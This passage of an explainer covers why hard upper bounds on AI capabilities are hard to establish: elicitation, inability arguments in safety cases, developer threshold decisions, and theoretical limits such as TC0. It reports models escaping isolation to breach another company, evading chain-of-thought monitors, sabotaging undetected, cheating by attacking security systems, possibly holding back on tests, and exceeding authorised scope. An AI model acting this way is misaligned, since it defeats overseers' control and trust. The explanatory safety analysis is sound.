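# Hard bounds on what AI systems can and cannot do, and why they are becoming harder to establish

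## What is a hard bound on an AI system's capability?

A hard bound on the capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a principled reason to believe that the system cannot do a particular thing. The reason might be a mathematical theorem, a law of physics or a known feature of the system's design. Repeated failure is not a hard bound, because it shows only that the system has not done the thing so far. People who assess AI systems for safety want hard bounds because a system that cannot cause a harm needs no further safeguard against it. But "cannot" is hard to define for a system whose results depend heavily on who uses it and how.

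### Language models and what people build from them

Most of the dispute over bounds now concerns language models. Given some text, a language model computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which are neural networks that pass the text through a fixed stack of layers and use a mechanism called attention to weigh how relevant each part of the text is to the others. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that developers set by training rather than by writing rules.

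The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides that training into stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on a very large amount of text and other data to produce a general "base model". In post-training, they refine it, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) or by rewarding good outputs. Training has no set end point, since anyone who has the weights can train the model further, often at a small fraction of the original cost.

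A transformer uses roughly the same amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, however hard the question. Developers work around this limit by having the model write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each step becomes input for the next, so a longer chain means more computation. Developers also add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A model that pursues a goal inside such a loop is called an AI agent. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring.

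### Capability as a maximum

A model may fail a task when given a plain prompt but succeed when given a better one. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists several methods: prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating many answers and picking the best, using a scaffold, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute estimates that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

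So it makes little sense to identify what a model can do with what it does by default. A better definition takes the best result over all the ways of using it. Fix a task and a model, and write *p*(*m*) for the success rate when people apply elicitation method *m*. The capability at budget *B* is then

*C*(*B*) = the maximum of *p*(*m*) over every method *m* that costs no more than *B*.

The budget may count money, computing time, skilled labour or some mixture. The definition needs one because a program that prints random characters will produce a correct proof of any short theorem if someone can wait long enough and check every page, and nobody wants to credit that program with mathematical ability. With unlimited spending, an assessor could also train a far stronger model on top of the original, in effect replacing it. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) gives a formal counterpart to this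 idea. It defines the set of decision rules that a system can carry out within a budget of *s*, and judges the system's capability at that budget by the best rule in the set.

The relevant budget depends on whom the assessor is worried about. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes "maximal capability evaluations", in which testers match their effort to what a relevant adversary could realistically achieve. A lone amateur and a national intelligence service have different budgets, so the same model has a different capability for each.

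The definition also needs a rule about which methods count. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say a model has a capability if it performs well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. Telling a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. Their account leaves out abilities that appear only after fine-tuning. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws a similar line between latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which need explicit training. The definition by budget is wider because it allows any further training that fits within *B*. That seems right for an assessor who fears theft of the weights, since a thief can train the model too. The narrower account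 may be better for an assessor who considers only customers typing into a chat window. Assessors should state which definition they use.

### Why a success and a failure do not weigh the same

A lower bound demonstrates that a system can do at least a certain amount. An upper bound demonstrates that it can do no more than a certain amount, whatever permitted method people try. An assessor can establish a lower bound by finding one method within the budget that works, but an upper bound requires that every method within the budget fails to exceed the bound, including methods that nobody has invented.

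Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, base much of their case on this point. Passing a test shows that a model has the ability, at least in that setting. A model that fails might still succeed with more training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with it, and they know of no principled way to tell when testers have found everything a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, likewise notes that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones, and it suggests treating results as valid for a limited time.

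Let *K* be the best success rate that anyone has reached within the budget. *K* can never exceed *C*(*B*), and new methods can raise it but never lower it. An assessor may have to withdraw a figure that was wrong from the start, for example because the answers had leaked into the training data, but this corrects an error and does not mean the model has become less capable. The assessor most wants to know the gap between *K* and *C*(*B*), but the test results do not show it.

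Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses odds to describe the imbalance between the evidence from successes and failures. If a test wrongly reports a success once in a hundred times, one reproduced success multiplies by about 100 the odds that the model can produce the output under some procedure. A run with no successes leaves those odds almost unchanged, however many prompts it contains, because a capable model that produces the output very rarely would probably also have produced no successes.

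To establish an upper bound, an assessor needs an argument that covers all the permitted methods at once. An upper bound that rests on such an argument is a hard bound. For example, suppose a model reads contracts and has to say whether a delivery was late. Two disputes have identical written contracts, but in one of them the parties agreed by telephone to extend the deadline. The right answers are opposite but the model's input is the same, so its average accuracy over the pair cannot exceed one half, however it is prompted and however long it reasons. Liu proves the general form of this result. The proof holds only while the input stays fixed, so the bound no longer applies if the model is also given the telephone records.

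### A worked example

Suppose a model attempts a benchmark of 100 tasks, each of which is to find a flaw in a piece of software. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Method | Cost per task | Tasks solved | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | $1 | 5% | *C*($1) is at least 5% |
| Prompt with tools | $10 | 40% | *C*($10) is at least 40% |
| Ten attempts with tools, and an automatic check for a correct answer | $100 | 70% | *C*($100) is at least 70% |

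An assessor who stops after the plain prompt can say that the model finds at least five of these flaws when simply asked. It does not follow that the model cannot find the other 95, and the later rows show that this conclusion would have been badly wrong. The 40% result took more resources to get but supports a stronger claim, and it suggests that much of the early failure came from the lack of tools.

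The 70% figure counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, which is fair only when someone can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. An attacker can do this by running each exploit, but a patient choosing among ten suggested doses cannot. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success on every task, ten attempts would solve more than 99% of the benchmark. They solved 70%, so the successes were concentrated in certain tasks. The system solved some tasks on almost every attempt and thirty on none.

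The assessor knows only that ten attempts of one kind failed on each of those thirty tasks. A bound of "at most 70% at $100 a task" would also have to hold for every other prompt and tool, and for every way of spending the benchmark's pooled budget of $10,000, including using part of it for further training.

None of the three numbers is the model's one true success rate. As Kaur stresses, a measured rate depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule and the sampling of tasks, so changing the procedure or the scoring changes the number even though the model stays the same. The 70% is a firm lower bound only for these 100 tasks. For similar tasks from the same source, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 60% to 78%, and that range doesn't cover real software work, which isn't drawn from a benchmark.

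Readers often cannot tell which row of such a table a published result belongs to. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined developers' reports on models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and o3. None of the reports gave full details of the elicitation or stated concretely what result would have falsified its conclusion about capability.

### Four meanings of "cannot" and four subjects for it

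Only the strict claim that a model cannot do something is an upper bound on its capability, and a safety argument from inability needs that claim. Three other claims are weaker. "The model does not do this" describes default behaviour. A model trained to refuse questions about explosives, for example, may know the answers perfectly well. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* a capability when it performs well on representative inputs, and that it may *possess* one it does not exhibit. "It has not yet done this" describes only the attempts made up to a certain date. "It cannot do this reliably" concerns the rate of success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the distinction between "cannot" and "cannot reliably" precise by fixing a computing budget and separating tasks on which the chance of success is practically zero from those on which it passes a threshold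 for dependable solving, with a wide band in between. How much the weaker claims are worth depends on the harm. For example, succeeding once in twenty attempts may be enough for an intruder who can keep trying, though it would be far too unreliable for flying a plane.

A claim about what AI cannot do may concern one trained model, the system that developers build from it, a whole family of designs such as transformers, or all computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A model that has to answer immediately may get the product of two twenty-digit numbers wrong, while a system that passes the multiplication to a calculator will get it right. A system can also have limits that its model does not. For example, a system without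 network access cannot send an email, but that limit no longer applies if someone copies the model and runs it elsewhere with network access.

A limit proved for all computers applies to every transformer and every individual model. One model's failure at a task is weak evidence that its whole family cannot do the task, and even weaker evidence that no machine can. But one model's success disproves both claims.

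Researchers often switch between these subjects. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that evaluate language models and estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general, although the experiments tested particular models. Their composite example is a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small model, without a reasoning mode, tools or web search, and states in its abstract that language models fail at diagnosis. That finding may well be accurate for the set-up tested, but they argue that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration.

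### Where a bound could come from

The idea of calculating such limits is older than the current models. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, wanted upper and lower bounds on a system's cognitive capacities as a function of its computing resources. Resources are one possible ground among six:

- Proof. A theorem excludes every method at once. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt.
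- Physics. No signal outruns light, so no system can react to a distant event before light from it could arrive.
- Design. The builders fixed or left out something that the task requires, as with the contract reader that never receives the telephone records.
- Resources. The task demands more computation, data or time than anyone can supply. Trying every possible 256-bit encryption key one by one is a standard case.
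- Testing. Skilled people with generous budgets tried to get the behaviour and failed. By definition, a bound with no other support is not a hard one.
- The nature of the system. Some philosophers hold that machines lack understanding or consciousness, and with it any ability that depends on having them.

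## Why do safety assessments need to know what a system cannot do?

A developer can use a safety case to defend its decision to release an AI system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a given setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapt the method to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). In their version, the developer describes the system and where it will run, lists the outcomes that must not happen, and argues that the chance of a catastrophe over a fixed period is below a set level, such as 0.1%.

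"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for the arrangement (deference). For AI systems, deference means accepting the judgement of a credible AI adviser.

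In an inability argument, the assessor claims that the system could not cause the harm even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power and no restrictions. If that is true, the assessor does not need to know how the system tends to behave or whether anyone is watching it. But the claim is hard to establish because it sets an upper bound on what the system can do in every setting where it might realistically end up.

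### The six premises of an inability argument

Clymer and colleagues break the argument into six premises, and it needs all of them.

1. *A red team has identified the ways in which the system could cause the harm.* A red team is a group of testers who play the attacker. If they think only of terrorists asking a chatbot for instructions, they will not test whether the system could earn money online and copy itself from server to server.
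2. *A system that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out those strategies.* Nobody can safely ask a model to build a real weapon, so testers use harmless stand-ins, such as questions about laboratory work. If a stand-in requires something that the real strategy does not, a dangerous system can fail it.
3. *The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.* One clear success removes this premise. The system may still be harmless, since a proxy can be easier than the real thing, but the developer now needs a different argument.
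4. *Fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the system has.* Testers usually train the system on human demonstrations. It might fail because the demonstrations were too few, because it would have solved the task in another way, or because an advanced system resisted the training. In any of these cases the failure reveals little about what the system can do.
5. *The system stays incapable while it is in use.* It may learn from its users, or someone with the weights may train it further. A bound that was true on the day of release would then stop being true.
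6. *The red team is about as inventive as the real users and the system itself.* Users go on experimenting after the red team has finished, and they may build better scaffolding. If they do, the testers have measured the system's capability at too small a budget.

The test scores bear directly on only the third premise. The others depend on judgements about the tests, the attackers and the future. If an assessor gives each of the six premises a 95% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If any premise is false, the argument no longer rules out a catastrophe, although one may not follow.

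Developers can add a margin of safety by showing that the system also fails much easier versions of the dangerous task. Clymer and colleagues consider the inability argument potentially strong for weak systems such as GPT-2, an early language model. They rate it poorly for powerful systems, because one that could automate half of all cognitive work could probably also do some of the dangerous tasks. They also worry that developers will overlook flaws in their own reasoning, so they recommend that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", an idea from the inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft.

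### A worked case: helping with cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It starts with a broad claim and replaces it with narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. It also notes "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

| Step | Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
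|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The narrower claims below, plus monitoring for new kinds of attack | Harm from a new kind of attack arrives before anyone can respond |
| Risk model | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding or exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure | Threat research and outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
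| Proxy tasks | A model that scores below the threshold on two sets of hacking exercises cannot give that help | Experiments with people, and expert estimates | The developer picks exercises on which the model does badly |
| Elicitation | The testers drew out the model's full ability | Fine-tuning, records of prompts and tools, audits | Attackers have better training data, or the model underperforms on purpose |
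| Result | The model scored below the threshold | Test scores and independent review | The testers made errors in running or scoring the exercises |

The hacking exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player has to retrieve a string of characters hidden in a target system. They are easy to score but harder to interpret, because the developer needs to know how well a non-expert and an apprentice would do with only an internet search, and volunteers in a study may be less determined than real attackers.

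Only part of the safety case's top claim is an inability claim. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so Goemans and colleagues propose watching for them after release, revising the safety case when one appears, and taking the model offline in an emergency. They acknowledge that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product. A company that has published the model's weights cannot withdraw them.

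The template also saves work by concentrating on the "easiest" attacks, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that a model acquires abilities in a predictable order, and some results in OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6* (2026) count against that. OpenAI tested models in simulated network attacks and counted a scenario as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol passed an intrusion-detection evasion scenario that the older GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, but it failed a firewall-evasion scenario that the older model had passed.

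### How a threshold becomes a decision

Companies turn this kind of reasoning into rules in their safety frameworks. A company sets a level of ability at which a model would become dangerous, chooses tests for it, and commits to safeguards for any model that reaches it. For example, under an early Anthropic standard that Clymer and colleagues cite, the company would take specific measures to secure a model's weights if the model could survive and replicate on the internet.

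*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels that OpenAI uses. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

Tests often leave open whether a model reaches the threshold, *T*. As before, *K* is the best result anyone has obtained and *C*(*B*) is the model's capability within the relevant budget. If *K* is at least *T*, this lower bound settles the question and the company has to act. If an assessor can establish that *C*(*B*) is less than *T*, the company can do without the extra safeguards. When neither holds, the model will be guarded if the company adds safeguards unless it can rule out the ability, but not if it waits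 until it has seen the ability. Under the more cautious policy, the developer must establish an upper bound to go without safeguards. As upper bounds get harder to establish, this policy puts unneeded safeguards on more harmless models.

### Decisions in practice

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards. It had ruled this out for its earlier models but could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it activated the safeguards as a precaution.

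In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI rated the updated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in biology and chemistry because each scored above the company's indicative thresholds on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The threshold on one test, a set of virology questions, was 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. These results gave OpenAI a lower bound on the models' capabilities, so it did not need to argue about what they could not do.

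OpenAI did need an inability argument to rate them below Critical. It used tests of biological design, on the hypothesis that designing a new pathogen is an important bottleneck. Sol fell far short of the thresholds on two tests. It scored about 5% on identifying proteins that bind to a target, against a threshold of 30%, and its DNA sequence designs beat those of a freely available program about 13% of the time, against a threshold of 90%. OpenAI skipped a third test because, under its majority rule, the result could not have changed the verdict. The July version of Sol had come much closer to the threshold on that test, scoring 0.529 against 0.600.

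The protein result also shows how hard it is to check the premise about elicitation. Each problem had five candidates, exactly one of which was a binder, but the testers did not tell the model this. Someone who knew this and picked one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time. Some of Sol's shortfall may therefore come from how the testers posed the problems.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI kept the updated models below Critical because their measured abilities were similar to those of the July versions, which it had already rated below Critical. For much the same reason, it did not rerun its tests of AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to advance AI research. Bounds carried over like this are only as reliable as the original ones. OpenAI also says it ran the models at maximum reasoning effort to get "an upper bound of capabilities", but later correctly calls the results "a lower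 bound for potential capabilities".

One day after publishing those results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had not yet established that Astra could do this, but it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored every use of it as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements.

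On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had broken through the protections of a hardened browser and had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of it. A company that waited for proof would have kept Astra under weaker controls for the 25 days between the first announcement and this conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests, which could have suggested that Astra did not meet the threshold.

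### Did inability arguments fail within a year?

Around the start of 2025, Buck Shlegeris, who researches AI evaluations, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported the prediction, along with evidence that fewer and fewer tests were still too hard for models. For example, on a benchmark of biological skills released in July 2024, a model had by September scored 75% at correcting laboratory instructions, close to human experts' 79%.

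The prediction was roughly right about the lower thresholds. Anthropic's inability argument about weapons failed within months, and in February 2026 OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. But the prediction was too sweeping about inability arguments in general. In August 2026 OpenAI was still using such arguments to argue that GPT-5.6 was below Critical. In September it reported that Astra was below its indicative threshold for High on a test of AI self-improvement, because it had solved only 78% of a set of real bugs from the company's own research.

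That last bound did not hold for long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and judged that it met the High threshold for self-improvement, a finding that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI still maintains that the model falls short of Critical in biology. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably right but is not confident. OpenAI's tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while one outside group found large improvements, and Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back.

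That suspicion is an inference from uneven scores, and other evidence gives it only limited support. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also found mixed changes rather than a distinct jump in biological ability, even though the tests included a version of the model without biological safeguards. But a model can still hold back when its safeguards are removed, so this result cannot settle the question.

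Each time the argument that a system cannot reach a capability threshold has failed, developers have argued instead that it cannot reach the next one. They can do this only while a higher threshold exists, and OpenAI has already reached the highest one on its cybersecurity scale.

### Can safety do without bounds?

Astra's release suggests that a developer does not need to show that its model is incapable of serious harm. OpenAI accepted that Astra had dangerous abilities and relied on safeguards and on evidence about the model's behaviour. People treat one another similarly. A bank would struggle to hire only people who are incapable of theft. As Shlegeris points out in Transformer, it expects to have some dishonest tellers and makes it hard for them to steal.

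A developer can also withhold a model because of its dispositions, without any finding about dangerous ability. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to users.

Many of the most useful systems could never support a full inability argument, which is a good reason not to demand one for every system. But the alternatives also depend on claims about what a system cannot do. Clymer and colleagues note that a control argument has the same structure as an inability argument, except that the developer has to show that users and models cannot get around the control measures.

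OpenAI found out in July 2026 that one such claim was false. Two models being tested broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, another AI company. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concludes that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. It now has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape its isolated systems. If they fail, that null result has the same weaknesses as a null result about hacking.

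Monitoring also depends on a bound. OpenAI's monitors read Astra's chain of thought for signs of harmful plans, which helps only if the model cannot do the necessary planning without writing it down. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model underperformed on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That inference is an upper bound on what the model can do unobserved, and it rests on not having found a counterexample.

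Safeguards against misuse assume a limit on what attackers can do. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, such as automatic classifiers, have to catch the rest. SecureBio found that an early version of Astra with its classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. The layers worked in this case, but confidence in them is justified only if the red team is about as inventive as real attackers.

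Even arguments from trustworthiness can depend on bounds, though they seem to do so the least, because a developer making one accepts that the system could cause harm and claims only that it will not. The evidence comes largely from observing the system's behaviour. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. OpenAI later clarified that an absence of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in every setting. One way to strengthen the argument, included in Clymer and colleagues' catalogue, is to add an inability argument showing that the model lacks the abilities it would need to fake good behaviour.

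These bounds are easier to defend than the original one because they are narrower. A developer who claims "this model cannot get past this monitor on this network" has much less to prove than one who claims "this model cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack", and can change the monitor or the network if a test goes badly. But the developer has to establish the bound again for each new model. According to findings that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading chain-of-thought monitoring than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only eleven weeks before.

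## What limits do mathematics and physics set on AI systems?

An assessor who could cite a theorem or law of physics that rules out an ability would not have to wonder whether the red team was inventive enough to find it. Researchers have proved many limits on machines, some of which apply to every computer, some only to transformers, and some to any system that learns from examples. Most of the proofs are sound, but each holds only under certain conditions, which often don't cover the abilities that worry assessors.

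### Can one program predict what every other program will do?

Turing's halting theorem has a short proof. Suppose a program, the decider, could tell for every program whether it will ever halt. The decider could then be used to build a second program, *D*. Given the text of any program, *D* runs the decider to find out whether that program would halt when fed its own text. *D* then loops forever if the decider outputs "yes" and stops if it outputs "no". When *D* is fed its own text, it does the opposite of what the decider predicts, so the decider is wrong about at least one program.

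Turing showed that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it halts. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalised this result to any property of a program's behaviour, rather than its text, that some programs have and others lack. One such property is that the program sometimes outputs a working exploit. If someone had a perfect test for this property, they could use it to find out whether any program *P* halts. They would write a new program that runs *P*, discards its output and then, if *P* finishes, prints an exploit. The new program prints an exploit exactly when *P* halts, so the test would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

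The theorem rules out a universal safety checker, a program that reads the code of any AI system and always determines correctly whether it will do harm. Even a superintelligent AI could not write one. But the theorem applies only to a checker that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. It still allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and it allows engineers to write a program together with a proof that it behaves properly, as the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, did.

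Rice's theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory and time. A language model with fixed weights and a cap on the length of its input and output has finitely many possible runs, so in principle someone could check them all. In practice nobody can, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10¹⁰⁰ different inputs of only 20 pieces. The difficulty of assessing a real model comes from this number of cases and has little to do with Rice's theorem.

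### Problems that take too long

A computer can solve many problems in principle but not in any reasonable time. Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the input, for instance as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve, and the class NP contains those for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. The Hindu's *IIT Bombay faculty takes a shot at a long-standing problem* gives the example of a hospital with 100 free beds and 250 patients, each with different needs. Checking a finished list of patients against the rules is quick, but drawing one up may be much harder.

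A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the task of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that make a logical formula true. Most researchers suspect that P and NP differ, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), but nobody has proved it. A proof of NP-hardness therefore rules out a fast method only if P and NP differ.

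NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, every fast method fails on some formulas, but those may not be the formulas that anyone needs to solve. In Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams says of SAT that "It's solved all the time in practice", and engineers rely on SAT programs to verify hardware and software. So an assessor cannot conclude from the NP-hardness of general planning that a model will fail to plan an attack, since the attacker can choose the target and will choose an easy one.

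Limits that apply to all computers also apply to people using computers. Roger Penrose has argued from Gödel's theorem that human thought is not subject to these limits, but even if he is right, they would not make a machine weaker than the programs people already use.

### Energy and the speed of light

Physics sets a minimum energy for some computations. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules as heat. Suppose an attacker tries every 256-bit encryption key and each trial erases only one bit. There are about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ keys, so the search needs at least 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, which the Sun would take nearly 3 × 10²² years to give off. Greater intelligence would not lower this minimum for an attacker using this method, but the calculation does not rule out a more efficient one. It also does not cover reversible computers,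 which in theory need not erase bits.

The speed of light limits reaction times only slightly on Earth, because a signal needs about 19 milliseconds to travel from London to New York.

Neither limit comes close to excluding human-level intelligence. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so physics evidently permits that level of intelligence at that power. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith nevertheless argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general mental ability of a human, is mathematically impossible. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can build will capture. Their opponents cite the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. Landgrebe and Smith find serious problems with that reply, and add that high benchmark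 scores prove little because test answers leak into training data.

Landgrebe and Smith's case is weakest in the step from "nobody can model this system accurately" to "no machine can act intelligently in it". Forecasters use imperfect models to make useful predictions about the weather, also a complex system, for several days ahead. People also get by without an accurate model of one another. The complaint about leaked answers is fair for many benchmarks but cannot apply to problems that no one had solved, and AI systems solved several of those in 2026. Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably answer that mathematics is a closed world, whereas their central claim is about open-ended environments whose past is a poor guide to their future. But that reply concedes a lot, because an AI system that could work only in closed, formal domains could still attack software.

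### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Limits on transformers are narrower, so an assessor might learn more from them about present systems. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved the best-known one in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. It applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited precision, meaning that the number of bits in each internal number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. When such a transformer has to answer immediately, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰.

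TC⁰ is the class of problems that a certain kind of circuit, or network of simple gates, can solve. The number of layers of gates stays the same however long the input gets, the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input's length, and each gate can test whether most of its inputs are 1. Such a circuit can do many operations at once, but it cannot carry out a series of steps that grows with the input if each step depends on the one before.

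Transformers have this weakness because they process all parts of a text in parallel, a design chosen so that training could run on many chips at once. Merrill and Sabharwal infer that any design that can be scaled up in this way will probably face similar restrictions. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the original result to far higher precision than any real model uses, and the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰.

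Take five objects in a row and a list of instructions for rearranging them. The task is to find the final order. With four instructions it looks like this:

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| Move the first to the end | A C D E B |
| Reverse the first three | D C A E B |
| Swap the second and the last | D B A E C |

The task is to compose a long list of rearrangements, which mathematicians call permutations. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that with five objects this is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. With four or fewer objects, the permutations have a simpler structure that TC⁰ circuits can exploit. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no fixed transformer of this kind can solve the five-object task in one pass for lists of every length.

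This result depends on the two classes being different, which most researchers believe but Barrington's theorem does not show. It also rules out only a model that can handle lists of every length. A model can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, which halves the list, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 instructions takes 10 rounds, and a list of about a million takes 20. If each round needs two layers, a model with 80 layers has room for 40 rounds, enough for a trillion instructions. The result therefore does not rule out success on any list that anyone would actually give such a model. When a real model fails on a list of 50 instructions, a more likely explanation is that training never produced weights that combine instructions in pairs.

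### What written steps add

The same task becomes easy if the model may write down the running product, as in the table's right-hand column. Each new line depends only on the line above and one instruction. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, so the work per line stays the same however long the list is.

A follow-up paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), shows how a transformer's abilities depend on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input. Logarithmic growth adds little. Linear growth lets the model solve more inherently sequential problems, such as the one above. With polynomial growth, and under certain assumptions about the attention mechanism, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve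 Inherently Serial Problems* (Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with *T* written steps can simulate any circuit of *T* gates, even if its internal numbers have constant precision. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* notes.

The TC⁰ result bounds only one way of using a transformer. Citing it as a limit on "language models" overlooks the main method developers use to get around it. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 theorems about perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, also applied to a restricted design.

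Models can also get around this limit without writing out intermediate steps. Looped transformers pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly before producing any text, so a person cannot read the work done in those loops. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews proofs that looped models can carry out polynomial-time computations and can match any deterministic chain of thought using as many loops as the chain has steps.

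All these theorems are about what some setting of the weights could do. Whether training would ever find that setting is a separate problem.

### Can a machine learn human-like behaviour from examples?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) to have proved that it cannot, at least not in a feasible amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has ideal conditions for building a human-like AI from data. The data consist of pairs, each a situation *s* and something a person did in it. Write *B* for the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ for those that would be human-like in situation *s*. The engineer must find a program *A* of limited length such that, with non-negligible probability over the sampling,

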